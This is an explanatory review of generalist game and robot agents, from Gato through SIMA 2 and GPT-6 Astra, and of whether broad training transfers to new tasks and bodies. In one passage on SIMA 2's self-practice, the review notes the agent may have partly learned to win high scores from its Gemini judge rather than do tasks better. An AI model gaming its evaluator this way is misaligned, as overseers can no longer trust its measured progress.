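It's less clear that interference explains the gap. The specialist shares its weights among 51 games and does well, so the result gives no reason to think that Atari games interfere with each other. The comparison tests the effect of adding 553 other tasks, which also cut the Atari games' share of training to 9.5%. If the specialist trained for a million steps too, it got more than ten times as much practice on the games as Gato. But Gato had already gone through the recordings about 40 times, and further passes usually help less and less. A specialist stopped after about 95,000 steps would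 have had the same amount of practice as Gato, and any remaining gap would be much better evidence of interference.

The count of games is also a coarse measure, because a game that slips from 105% of the human average to 95% drops out of the total just like one that falls to zero.

Reed and colleagues take the specialist's lead as a sign that Gato would do better with more capacity, and say they kept the network small so that it could control the real robot in real time. To close the remaining gap with the single-game experts, they suggest either more capacity or offline reinforcement learning, which also learns from recordings but uses the rewards to identify which actions were worth copying.

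### Would a larger Gato have caught up?

To test the effect of size, Reed and colleagues trained versions of Gato with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. At the same number of training tokens, each larger network had a clearly higher average score across the domains. An even larger Gato would probably have scored higher. But they trained no Atari specialists at the two smaller sizes, so we can't tell from this test whether the gap between generalist and specialist narrows as networks grow.

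*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* gives the capacity explanation some support. Its networks trained on only about two hours of play per game. Beyond a certain size, enlarging the shared network improved predictions on all 26 Atari games, whereas enlarging single-game networks worsened predictions on some games. Adding capacity therefore seems safer when many games share the network.

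The Atari scores of the other two generalists, however, suggest that size is not the main limit. GEA has about six times as many parameters as Gato, and JAT has less than a sixth as many, yet all three reach between 30% and 33% of their experts' scores. If size were the main limit, GEA would probably be well ahead. This is weak evidence, because the data and experts differ and GEA could see only a few recent frames.

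A second specialist shows that some domains need little capacity. Reed and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter network on all 50 Meta-World tasks, using recordings from a separate expert for each, and it succeeded 96.6% of the time. Gato, with 15 times the parameters, averaged 87.0% of the expert score on 45 of these tasks. The two figures are not directly comparable because they use different measures, and the networks had different recordings and different information about the scene. Reed and colleagues reasonably interpreted the result as evidence that their design works at a small size.

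The way tasks share weights may matter as much as the number of weights. Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model for All Tasks*, trained one agent on eight Atari games by reinforcement learning. With a plain shared transformer, the agent mastered Pong, but its score on the more complex Seaquest rose and then collapsed, while a growing share of the network's internal units became inactive. Switching to a mixture of experts prevented this, and the resulting agent performed about as well as single-game agents on a set of 26 games. A mixture of experts adds parameters and also lets games use different ones, so it's hard to say which change helped. Gato may have avoided such a collapse because it learned by copying finished recordings, so the actions it had to predict never changed during training.

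### Would offline reinforcement learning have helped?

DeepMind researchers later tested the other suggestion. Springenberg, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models*, trained networks of about a billion parameters on 132 robot-control tasks, including Gato's Control Suite recordings. These are the average scores on 32 Control Suite tasks:

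| Training method | Share of expert score |
|---|---|
| Gato | 63.6% |
| Imitating successful episodes only | 75.8% |
| Imitating all episodes and also predicting future reward | 84.6% |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 87.7% |
| The same, tuned separately for each dataset | 92.1% |

The first improvement, of 12 points, needed no reinforcement learning. Springenberg and colleagues credit their improved design, though their network also didn't have to learn Atari games or text. Predicting future reward as a side task also seems to have helped, even when the network didn't use the predictions to choose its actions. Moving to offline reinforcement learning gained only three more points, and the uncertainty ranges of the two methods overlap.

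Offline reinforcement learning made much more difference where the recordings were bad. On a simulated stacking task where only 28% of the recorded attempts succeeded, the two models trained by imitation succeeded 17% and 11% of the time, and the one trained with offline reinforcement learning succeeded 55% of the time. This method can therefore exceed the limit that imitation sets, but Gato's recordings were mostly good enough that this limit wasn't its main problem. Springenberg and colleagues saw no strong signs that training on some tasks improved performance on others, and suggest that the tasks overlapped too little.

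Szot and colleagues did find such signs, in a comparison close to the one that Gato lacks. They trained a small version of GEA, with 500 million parameters, either on all its domains or on one at a time, with the same number of training steps in each case. The generalist therefore had less practice on each domain than the specialist did, as Gato presumably had on Atari. It nevertheless scored higher on all five benchmarks they report:

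| Benchmark | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| CALVIN (simulated robot arm) | 35.5 | 48.0 |
| Habitat Pick (picking up objects in simulated houses) | 54.5 | 57.0 |
| BabyAI | 82.1 | 84.7 |
| AndroidControl (using phone apps) | 48.9 | 50.5 |
| Procgen | 23.7 | 24.5 |

With about 200 test episodes per benchmark, only the gain on CALVIN is clearly larger than chance. A gain was also most to be expected there, because much of GEA's other data shows robot arms handling objects. Scores on the video games, which have less in common with the rest of the data, rose by less than a point.

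## Did broad training help Gato and later game agents with tasks they had never seen?

GEA's gains from broad training were on benchmarks that its training data covered. A harder test is whether training on many tasks helps with a task missing from the data. Reed and colleagues tested this on Gato in 2022, and later researchers held out whole games from training.

### Four held-out tasks

Reed and colleagues removed four tasks from Gato's training data: swinging a pole upright on a moving cart in the Control Suite, completing an assembly task with Meta-World's simulated robot arm, collecting apples in the right order in a DM Lab level, and playing the Atari game Boxing.

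Gato's input was too short to hold an informative demonstration. In early trials on new environments, prompting it with part of one worked no better than giving it no prompt. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the network on each task.

To find out which training data helped, "A Generalist Agent", the paper that introduced Gato, compared four starting points: a network pretrained on all of Gato's data, one pretrained only on data from the held-out task's domain, one pretrained only on text and images, and one with random weights. To save computing, all four had 364 million parameters, about a third of Gato's size. Each was then fine-tuned on between 1 and 1,000 good demonstrations of the held-out task.

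| Held-out task | Best starting point | Text and images alone, compared with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | All data, then same domain | No benefit |
| Assembly | All data, then same domain (smaller gap) | Worse |
| Apples in DM Lab | All data and same domain about equal | Better |
| Atari Boxing | Random weights | Worse |

Cartpole and assembly give the network positions and speeds as numbers, not images, so it isn't surprising that training on captions and web pages didn't help. The all-data network's advantage on these two tasks probably came from other control data, such as data from the other simulated bodies. If the networks all trained for equally long, its win on assembly is more impressive than it looks, because only 9% of its training samples came from Meta-World.

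In DM Lab, the same-domain network already came close to the maximum score of 19, which left little room for other data to help. Gato's data included 254 other DM Lab levels, so it contained many levels related to the held-out one. Training on text and images did help on this task. Reed and colleagues suggest that DM Lab's scenes look natural enough for a network to benefit from training on photographs.

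On Boxing, starting from random weights seemed to work better than any pretraining, even pretraining on other Atari games. The researchers think the game looks too different from the rest of the data. They also point to earlier work that found transfer between Atari games difficult, because the games differ so much in appearance, controls and strategy.

Only the comparison between the all-data and same-domain networks tests breadth. Breadth helped on two tasks and made no difference on a third, while on Boxing neither kind of pretraining helped. Four tasks are too few to estimate how often broad training would help with a new task.

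### New shapes and a new goal for the robot arm

Gato controlled a real robot arm that had to stack a red block on a blue one and ignore a green one. The training data held about 387,000 successful attempts in simulation and 15,000 on the real robot. None of them used the five sets of block shapes that Reed and colleagues kept for testing.

Without fine-tuning, Gato stacked the new shapes about as well as an earlier network trained by imitation on this task alone. On three of the five sets, Gato succeeded 24.5%, 50.5% and 66.5% of the time, compared with 23%, 39.3% and 66% for the earlier network. Sharing weights with hundreds of other tasks did not obviously harm Gato's stacking, but these results are weak evidence that it helped.

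The researchers then fine-tuned Gato on demonstrations with the test shapes. With ten demonstrations, it matched the expert that had recorded them, and with 100 or 1,000 it did slightly better. In simulation, larger networks generally needed fewer demonstrations, and the smallest, with 79 million parameters, was clearly worse than the other two.

Ten demonstrations is very few, but Gato had already trained on some 400,000 successful attempts at the same task with other shapes. A further test in simulation, again with 364-million-parameter networks, separated the effect of those attempts from that of the other training data. The network pretrained on stacking alone did best overall. After a single demonstration, it matched a specialist that had trained by offline reinforcement learning on 35,000 episodes with the test shapes. When there were many demonstrations, even a network pretrained only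 on the Control Suite's simulated bodies beat the one pretrained on all the data. Gato's broad training was therefore worse preparation for stacking than narrow training. Reed and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, at Gato's scale, between generality and learning one task quickly.

Gato's most striking robot result came from a stacking task with a new goal. Every stacking example in its training put a red block on a blue one, and the new task was to put blue on green. The researchers spent 2 hours and 45 minutes guiding the real arm through 500 demonstrations, then fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated examples of the new task. Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. It usually moved toward the blue block and sometimes got it on top of the green one, but the stack almost never held.

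This shows that pretraining helped a lot, but not which part of it helped. Gato had already trained on thousands of examples of the same arm gripping, lifting and placing blocks, while the other network had to learn all of that from 500 demonstrations. It would have been fairer to compare Gato with a network pretrained only on red-on-blue stacking. Given the results in simulation, that network might well have matched or beaten Gato.

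### Was scale all that remained?

Gato's release in May 2022 set off an argument about how close researchers were to general intelligence. Nando de Freitas, who oversaw the project at DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that the game was over and that what remained was scale. Besides more parameters, his list of remaining work included better memory, more modalities and new kinds of data. Reed and colleagues were more measured in the paper, predicting that performance on all tasks would rise with parameters, data and compute, and that scaling up and refining the same approach could produce a useful general-purpose agent.

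Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, doubted that scaling would be enough. A common objection was that Gato had many skills but showed little transfer between them, so it resembled a collection of specialists stored in one network.

Gato's results give de Freitas some support, since larger versions scored higher on the trained tasks and learned to stack new shapes from fewer demonstrations. But a specialist model might have improved just as much with size. To show that scale turns many skills into general ability, the researchers would have needed to find that the advantage of broad over narrow pretraining grows with model size, and they compared the two at only one size.

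The critics were right that narrower training worked better for Boxing and stacking. But the all-data network learned cartpole and assembly best, so they would be wrong to claim there was no transfer at all. Weak transfer at 364 million parameters is also little evidence about much larger networks, since in translation and in networks for speech and text, interference at small sizes turned into a gain at larger ones.

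### Five new Atari games

Boxing was a single game, so it could easily have been an exception. In the same month as Gato, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) published a broader test in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*. They trained one 200-million-parameter network on 41 Atari games and held out five others: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner.

Their recordings came from agents at every stage of learning, so a network that simply imitated them would copy a lot of bad play. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues trained the network to predict the return, meaning the total reward still to come, before it predicts each action. When it plays, the program picks a return $R$ at random, using the following expression as the log of its relative probability:

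$$\ln P(R)+10\times\frac{R-R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}}}$$

$P(R)$ is the probability that the network gives to that return, and the possible returns run from −20 to 100. A return 12 points higher adds 1 to the expression, which makes the program about 2.7 times as likely to pick it, relative to the lower one, as $P(R)$ alone would. The network then predicts an action that fits the chosen return. This favors good play while avoiding scores to which the network gives almost no probability.

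On the 41 training games, the network averaged 126% of the human score, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results. The recordings averaged 101%. Specialists trained on one game each still did better.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the network on each of the five held-out games, using 1% of the recordings, or about a million steps of play. It beat every other method they tried on all five. This is a poor measure of the benefit of pretraining, because the network they trained from scratch used a different method, conservative Q-learning, which is a form of offline reinforcement learning. But they also pretrained a network with conservative Q-learning on the 41 games, and it too beat the one trained from scratch. So experience of other Atari games helped with new ones when the method stayed the same.

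It isn't clear why pretraining helped on these five games and not on Boxing. The quality of the fine-tuning data may be part of the reason. Gato's Boxing demonstrations all showed good play, which even a network that starts from random weights can learn to copy. A random sample of play of mixed quality is harder to learn from.

The effect of network size on transfer depended on the training method. Larger versions of the main network learned the new Atari games better, but larger networks trained with conservative Q-learning did much worse than smaller ones, which Lee and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

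### New 3D games

Atari games look very different from one another, and the same button can do different things in each. Modern 3D games have more in common. In most of them, the player walks around a landscape, looks around with the mouse, and clicks on objects to pick them up.

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) introduced SIMA, a DeepMind agent that follows short instructions, such as "go to the spaceship", in commercial video games and research environments. It receives only the instruction and the images on the screen, and acts through a keyboard and mouse. It learned by imitating human players.

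The researchers compared three kinds of agent in seven environments. The main agent trained on all seven, along with some other data. Specialists trained on one environment each, and held-out agents trained on everything except their test environment. The main agent scored 67% higher than the specialists on average and beat them in all seven. Nearly all the agents trained for 1.2 million steps, so the main agent had less practice in each environment than its specialist did.

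This is much stronger evidence of transfer than anything in Gato's results, though the gain may be inflated because a specialist with little data can overfit when it trains for too long. The researchers guarded against this for Goat Simulator 3, the game with the least data, by picking the specialist's best stopping point, but not for the other games.

The held-out agents are a more direct test of performance on new games because they had no fine-tuning. They nearly always did better than an agent that ignored the instructions, and in some environments they matched or beat the specialist. The held-out agents could walk down a hill or grab an object of a given color, because those skills work the same way in many games, but the specialists were better at actions specific to one game.

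Some of the held-out environments weren't entirely new. SIMA processes images with pretrained networks, which the researchers had further trained on footage from several of the games, sometimes including the held-out one. The exception is Goat Simulator 3, which those networks had never trained on. The held-out agent still did about as well there as the specialist, but the specialist had little data to learn from, so it was a fairly weak baseline.

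SIMA was also far from mastering even the games it trained on. On a set of tasks in the space game No Man's Sky, it succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 60% for experienced players and 11% for an agent without language.

SIMA used the same keyboard and mouse controls across games, so it avoided the problem of agents with different actions. Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof (2025), in *Making Universal Policies Universal*, studied that problem in BabyAI's grid world by giving several agents different sets of moves. One shared network predicts what the next three views of the grid should look like, and a small separate network for each agent works out which moves would produce them. Pooling the agents' data improved task completion by up to 42.20% compared with using one agent's data. BabyAI is a very simple world, but the result suggests that agents with different moves can still share knowledge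 of what should happen next.

### Starting from a network trained on the web

Gato and SIMA's main network both learned to act from scratch, though SIMA had help from pretrained image networks. Later generalists started from complete models that could already process images and text. For GEA, Szot and colleagues measured how much this mattered. They kept the design and the game and robot data the same, and changed which parts of the 500-million-parameter network started with pretrained weights:

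| Benchmark | Both parts pretrained | Image encoder only | Language model only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects in simulated houses | 57.0 | 34.5 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| CALVIN (simulated robot arm) | 48.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BabyAI | 84.7 | 70.6 | 49.4 | 44.4 |
| Using phone apps | 50.5 | 28.3 | 26.4 | 14.1 |
| Procgen | 24.5 | 24.5 | 7.6 | 7.4 |

Pretraining added 17 to 48 points, whereas data from other games and robots had added 1 to 13. With more training on the game and robot data, a network that started from scratch might have caught up somewhat, but the differences are very large.

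Text and images helped on only one of Gato's four held-out tasks. GEA may have benefited more because its starting model was already good at interpreting pictures and all its tasks involve images, unlike Gato's cartpole and assembly tasks. The table fits this explanation, because the image encoder mattered more than the language model on every benchmark.

GEA's tests include some new material, such as new houses and, in CALVIN, a new background and new wording for the instructions. These are smaller changes than a new game, and the games and types of task are the same as in training. Szot and colleagues acknowledge that GEA can't operate in arbitrary new environments without further training.

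Additional training runs also weaken the case that training on all domains helped GEA everywhere. In the main comparison, the generalist beat the specialists on all five benchmarks. But when the researchers trained the generalist three more times with different random seeds, it averaged 49.5 at picking up objects, below the specialist's 54.5, and 81.7 on BabyAI, just below the specialist's 82.1. It was still clearly ahead only on CALVIN (43.8 against 35.5) and Procgen (27.2 against 23.7).

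Szot and colleagues found the same split when they trained networks on just two domains at a time. Performance on CALVIN and Procgen improved a lot when they were paired with other domains, while performance on BabyAI and on picking up objects fell in several pairings. The specialists had only one run each, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the split appeared in two separate experiments.

Later training on some tasks can also make a generalist worse at others. GEA's Atari score, for example, fell from 40.3 to 32.7 after reinforcement learning in three other environments.

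### SIMA 2 in games it had never played

DeepMind combined a pretrained model with broad game training in SIMA 2, which it announced in November 2025. The team further trained Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller general models, to imitate human gameplay, then used reinforcement learning in the training games (SIMA Team, 2025). The agent writes its keyboard and mouse commands as text and can reason in words before it acts.

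SIMA 2 was tested on three games that were held out of its training completely. In The Gunk, an adventure game, the agent got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving it instructions, but its success rate wasn't measured. In Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in June 2024, its success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than the first SIMA's. Of the 50 kinds of task tested in Minecraft, the first SIMA completed only two, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 completed 26 at least some of the time.

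How new ASKA and Minecraft were to the agent is debatable. SIMA 2 had never trained on Minecraft gameplay, but the web is full of writing and pictures about the game, and Gemini had learned from a lot of web data. The SIMA Team chose Minecraft partly to see whether the agent could use that knowledge. ASKA is a better test because it is recent and less famous, though it shares mining, crafting and building with many of the training games.

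SIMA 2's success seems to depend on having both a general model and game training. Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, even after the team had put considerable effort into the prompts. The first SIMA had game training but no general model, and it did badly in the held-out games. It is unclear how much each contributed, because SIMA 2 also had reinforcement learning and a somewhat different set of games.

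The clearest sign of transfer from text to action is that SIMA 2 can follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all the instructions in its gameplay data were in English. It can also interpret an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree. As with Google's Portuguese-to-Spanish translation, the network combined two things it had learned separately.

The SIMA Team also recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft. On their first attempts, they succeeded at about 32% of a sample of tasks in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft. The team concluded that SIMA 2's initial ability in a new game is approaching a person's, but warned against reading too much into the comparison. People tended to run out of time, while the agent tended to explore badly. The team counted only people's first attempts because people learned a game's basics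 within two or three tasks.

Learning to play games made SIMA 2 worse at other tasks, even though the team mixed some of Gemini's original training data into the game data to prevent forgetting. Compared with the original Gemini Flash-Lite, its scores fell by 8.4% on a coding test, 15.4% on competition mathematics and 19.5% on difficult science questions. The team calls these losses minor, but a drop of nearly a fifth seems larger than that. The losses would hardly matter to someone who wants a companion in a video game, but they do matter for a network that is supposed to do everything.

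### Practice without human demonstrations

Gato needed demonstrations to improve at a new task. The SIMA Team let SIMA 2 practice in ASKA without any. One Gemini model suggested tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model watched the video and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. The team then trained the agent on its own scored attempts and repeated the cycle.

The researchers first used a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially reached the success threshold of 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it passed the threshold on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

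The model that gave these scores also supplied the scores SIMA 2 trained on, so the agent may have partly learned to get high scores from that model rather than to do the tasks better. More reassuringly, in a separate test with a person giving instructions, the improved agent got much further through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings than the original SIMA 2, and it built a shelter within an hour.

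This practice changes the weights, so the improved agent's results in ASKA no longer show what broad training alone can do in an unseen game. But the benefits of practice can carry over to other places. After SIMA 2 practiced in city scenes created by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds, it scored higher than before on most tasks in natural landscapes where it hadn't practiced. These tasks mainly involved finding an object and walking to it.

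## Do robots gain from data recorded on other robots, on people and on the web?

Robot data are harder to get than game or text data, because someone usually has to operate a real machine in real time to record them. Game agents can practice in many copies of a game at once, and language models learn from existing text. A recording from one robot may also be of little use to another. Two robot arms can differ in their joints, cameras and grippers, and in how often they need a new command, so the same commands can move them differently.

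If sharing weights helps wherever data are scarce, robots have a lot to gain. Gato's block-stacking results couldn't show whether data from one robot help another, because all its real-world recordings came from the same kind of arm.

### One network, several bodies

RoboCat, a DeepMind model based on Gato, handles different robot bodies by varying the number of tokens it produces for each action. Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (*RoboCat*, 2023) trained it on two makes of robot arm, Sawyer and Panda, both simulated and real. Actions for the real Sawyer arms had five numbers, and actions for the others had seven: three for moving the gripper, three for turning it and one for opening or closing it. The network learned to infer from the context how many to produce.

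Another solution is to give every action the same length. If the most complicated robot needs 14 numbers and a simpler one needs seven, a program adds seven zeros to each of the simpler robot's commands in the training data and ignores the extra outputs when that robot is running.

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco robotics company, pads commands in this way in its pi-0 model, and also gives the model a separate action module with its own weights. The rest of the network processes the images and the instruction, and the module turns the result into movement using a method called flow matching. In training, the module receives a recorded action $a$ blended with random numbers $\varepsilon$:

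$$x_\tau=(1-\tau)\,\varepsilon+\tau a$$

Here $\tau$, between 0 and 1, sets the blend. The module learns to predict the difference $a-\varepsilon$. To produce a new action, it starts from fresh random numbers and follows its predictions in small steps. If the random value for one joint is −0.2 and the right command is 0.6, the difference is 0.8, and ten steps of 0.08 bring the value to 0.6. The module produces all the numbers of an action together, which is faster than producing them token by token.

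Engineers can also have the network output a target position and angle for the gripper instead of joint commands. A geometric calculation called inverse kinematics then converts that target into joint angles for the particular arm. The network no longer has to handle differences in joints, but the robots still differ in reach, strength and camera position.

### RoboCat and a hand it had never controlled

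Bousmalis and colleagues gave RoboCat each task as a picture of the finished result, such as an apple in a bowl. They could train it even on failed attempts, because the last frame of any recording can serve as the goal picture for that recording. Unlike Gato, RoboCat also learned to predict image tokens five timesteps ahead, and the researchers found that this improved performance.

RoboCat was tested on a new body, a KUKA arm with a three-fingered hand, which needs 14 numbers per action and was absent from the main training. After fine-tuning on 1,000 human-controlled demonstrations, RoboCat picked up gears with it 86% of the time. That is a good result for a few hours of data collection, but to know how much the data from other arms contributed, one would need to compare it with the same network trained only on the KUKA demonstrations.

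RoboCat also generated some of its own training data. The researchers fine-tuned a copy on 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of a new task, had it practice on real robots, and added the recordings to the data for the next version. They reused the recordings rather than the copy's weights because a fine-tuned copy may get worse at older tasks. With 500 demonstrations per task, an early version succeeded at unfamiliar tasks 36% of the time, and a later one 74%. The later version had trained on both more varied tasks and recordings of robots practicing, so the increase can't be attributed to variety alone.

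### What the web added

RT-2, which Google introduced the same year, was the first vision-language-action model. Its developers took a network already trained on images and text and trained it further on about 130,000 robot demonstrations (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). RT-2 output its commands as strings of numbers, so it could use the same vocabulary to answer questions about pictures and to move an arm.

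Google's researchers varied both the size of the network and its use of web data. The table shows how often the robot succeeded with objects, backgrounds and rooms that were missing from the demonstrations:

| Training | 5 billion parameters | 55 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data only, from random weights | 9% | not tried |
| Web data first, then robot data | 42% | 52% |
| Web data first, then robot and web data together | 44% | 63% |

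The step from 9% to 42% exaggerates the benefit of web data, because 130,000 demonstrations are too few to train a network of 5 billion weights well from scratch. RT-1, an earlier Google model with only 35 million parameters, scored 32% after learning from the same demonstrations, and the largest RT-2 scored about twice that. Continuing to train on web data made much more difference to the larger network, perhaps because it had room to learn robot control without losing what it had already learned.

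The web data helped RT-2 interpret new instructions, such as one to move a banana to the number 3, but gave it no physical skills beyond those in the demonstrations. Williams notes that the largest version needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second.

### Pooling data from many laboratories

The Open X-Embodiment project, also from 2023, pooled over a million recordings of 22 robot bodies from laboratories around the world. The researchers trained two shared models on part of this collection, RT-1-X with 35 million parameters and RT-2-X with 55 billion.

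In five laboratories with small datasets, RT-1-X succeeded on average 50% more often than the method each laboratory had developed for its own data (for example, 60% of the time instead of 40%). The laboratories' methods had different designs from RT-1-X, so the pooled data may not explain the whole gain.

For robots with a lot of data, the comparison is cleaner, because the specialist and the small shared model had the same design:

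| Robot | Specialist, RT-1 | Shared, RT-1-X | Shared, RT-2-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm at Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm at Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google's own robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

The small shared model did worse than the specialist on all three robots. The large one, RT-2-X, did better on one and about the same on the other two. The researchers concluded that the small model had too little capacity to absorb such varied data, much as small multilingual translation models lose quality in languages with plenty of text. But RT-2-X was also trained on web data, so size isn't the only difference between the two models.

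Another of the project's experiments gives better evidence that one robot can learn from another. The researchers tested Google's robot on skills that appeared in the WidowX recordings but not in its own. RT-2, trained without the other robots' data, succeeded 27.3% of the time, and RT-2-X, trained with it, succeeded 75.8% of the time. When they removed the main WidowX dataset from RT-2-X's training, its success rate fell to 42.8%, so most of the gain depended on recordings of a different arm performing those skills.

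In later work, small networks also benefited less from large robot datasets. 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, a Chinese technology report, describes tests by the American company Generalist on up to 270,000 hours of recordings. A model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while one with 6 billion clearly benefited. Transfer to new tasks became more reliable at about 7 billion parameters and above.

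### Leaving out one source at a time

Physical Intelligence built pi-0.5 (2025) to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. That data included only about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots doing such work. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including stationary arms in other homes, different robots in laboratories, and web images and text.

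The company then retrained the model without one source at a time. Removing the data from either the arms in other homes or the laboratory robots made the model considerably worse at household tasks. Removing the web data had little effect on those tasks, but made the robot worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object. This fits with RT-2, where web data mainly helped the model work out what people wanted.

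Later in 2025, Physical Intelligence tested recordings of people as training data. The researchers treated a person as another kind of robot, using tracked hand positions in place of gripper commands. They then tested the robot on task variations that appeared only in the human recordings, such as a rule for sorting eggs.

Training on varied robot data helped the model learn from recordings of people, whose bodies are unlike any robot's. For a model trained on many tasks, places and robots, these recordings nearly doubled performance on new variations that appeared in none of the robot data. They were of little use to models trained on only a narrow range of robot data. The model's internal vectors for human and robot scenes also became more alike as the robot data became more varied.

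NVIDIA reports that training on human videos helps GR00T N1.5, its model for humanoid robots. It also trained the model on synthetic recordings instead of real ones, using 50 for each of eight new behaviors. The model then succeeded 47% of the time on average, ranging from 15% for moving a computer mouse to 90% for pressing a button. So synthetic data can teach a robot a behavior that nobody has recorded on it, but often not well enough for practical use.

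*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) presents motion transfer, a training method meant to help robots share skills. The team used one set of weights for a two-armed tabletop robot called ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms and a humanoid called Apollo. They compared a model trained on one robot's data with models trained on data from all three, with and without motion transfer. Adding the other robots' data generally helped, and motion transfer helped further. Some skills recorded only on ALOHA also worked on the humanoid.

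BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* reports that Physical Intelligence's newer generalist, pi-0.7, matched the company's own specialist models at making coffee, folding laundry and assembling boxes. But the company built all the models compared, and it acknowledges that such results are hard for outsiders to check because robotics lacks standard benchmarks.

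### One demonstration, no training

All these models needed further training to learn a new task reliably. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a robot model that can attempt a new task after a single 3- to 12-second demonstration, without changing its weights.

The demonstration consists of sensor readings and movements, and goes into the model's input, as worked examples do for a language model. Gato's input was too short for this to work. GEN-1.5's input covers 30 seconds, enough for the demonstration and what the robot is currently seeing. The model produces 100 movement commands a second.

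After one demonstration, GEN-1.5 succeeded an average of 59% of the time on ten short tasks, such as opening a zipper, unscrewing a jar and taking money out of a wallet. It reached 83% after ten training updates on 5 minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations. The updates changed the weights by less than 0.15%, which suggests that the model already had most of the necessary skills.

Much of this data comes from people who work in homes, warehouses and factories while holding a pair of robot-like grippers, so their movements are already in a form that a robot can copy. According to 极客公园, Generalist had collected more than 500,000 hours by April 2026. The company trained about 99% of the previous model's weights from scratch, without starting from a language model. If GEN-1.5 followed the same approach, its skills come much less from web data than RT-2's did.

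Some demonstrations came from sources even less like the robot. GEN-1.5 could follow demonstrations recorded in a simulator, though its training data contained no simulations. In some cases, it could also copy a task after a person performed it with bare hands in front of the robot's cameras.

It is unclear how new the ten tasks were. Generalist did not deliberately add them to the training data, but half a million hours of ordinary work probably include many jars and zippers. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, is cautiously optimistic but points out that success from one demonstration depends on how close the task is to the training data. Generalist also doesn't report a success rate without any demonstration, which would be a useful comparison because the model could guess what to do from seeing a jar on a table.

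### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

A month later, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released mainly for office work, programming and science, turned out to be good at controlling robots. Researchers tested it on RoboDojo, a benchmark that Chen, Chen and colleagues had introduced in July (*RoboDojo*, 2026). The benchmark has 42 simulated tasks, all for the same two-armed robot, and 18 real-world tasks on three kinds of robot. The simulated tasks test five skills: coping with changed scenes, precision, long sequences of steps, memory, and following open-ended instructions.

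Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, ran Astra 50 times on each simulated task, without fine-tuning it. At each turn, Astra received three camera images and the position of the arms, and chose where the grippers should go next. Ordinary software worked out the joint movements. Astra completed 22.5% of the tasks on average, more than any of the 40 specialised models on the public leaderboard. These are its success rates beside those of the two best specialists:

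| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 14.9% |

Astra's lead comes from two of the five skills. Without the open-ended instructions, DM0.5 would be ahead, averaging 23.7% to Astra's 20.4%. The models differ even more on individual tasks. Astra arranged objects to solve an equation 40% of the time, while no specialist ever did. It built a tower 2% of the time, against 79% for the best specialist, and in one recorded attempt it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block.

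The comparison favored Astra in one respect, because Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, and Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the specialists with that information. Giving Astra one demonstration of a task did not improve its overall performance, so Astra did not show the kind of learning that Generalist reports for GEN-1.5.

Astra also did better in other simulated tests. Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) cites an NVIDIA study in which an agent based on Astra succeeded at 74.8% of object-handling tasks, compared with 51.0% for the best specialist.

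### Real robots don't wait

Astra was also slow. It averaged 18.56 seconds per decision in one NVIDIA test, according to *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026), a survey of the Chinese robotics industry. GEN-1.5 would issue over 1,800 commands in that time. In another team's test, Astra took more than four hours to put a pen in a holder, at a cost of $55.

Precision was also a problem on real robots. Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in 2 of 20. Zhang and colleagues stopped their own tests on real arms after 33 recorded trials because Astra's commands were damaging the equipment.

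*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared nine general models on six RoboDojo tasks with a real two-armed robot. Each model had at most 40 actions per attempt and received partial credit for finishing part of a task. The best models averaged 45% to 48% but rarely completed a whole task. Astra graded the attempts from video, which could have biased the results, but models from Google and Anthropic were among the highest scorers.

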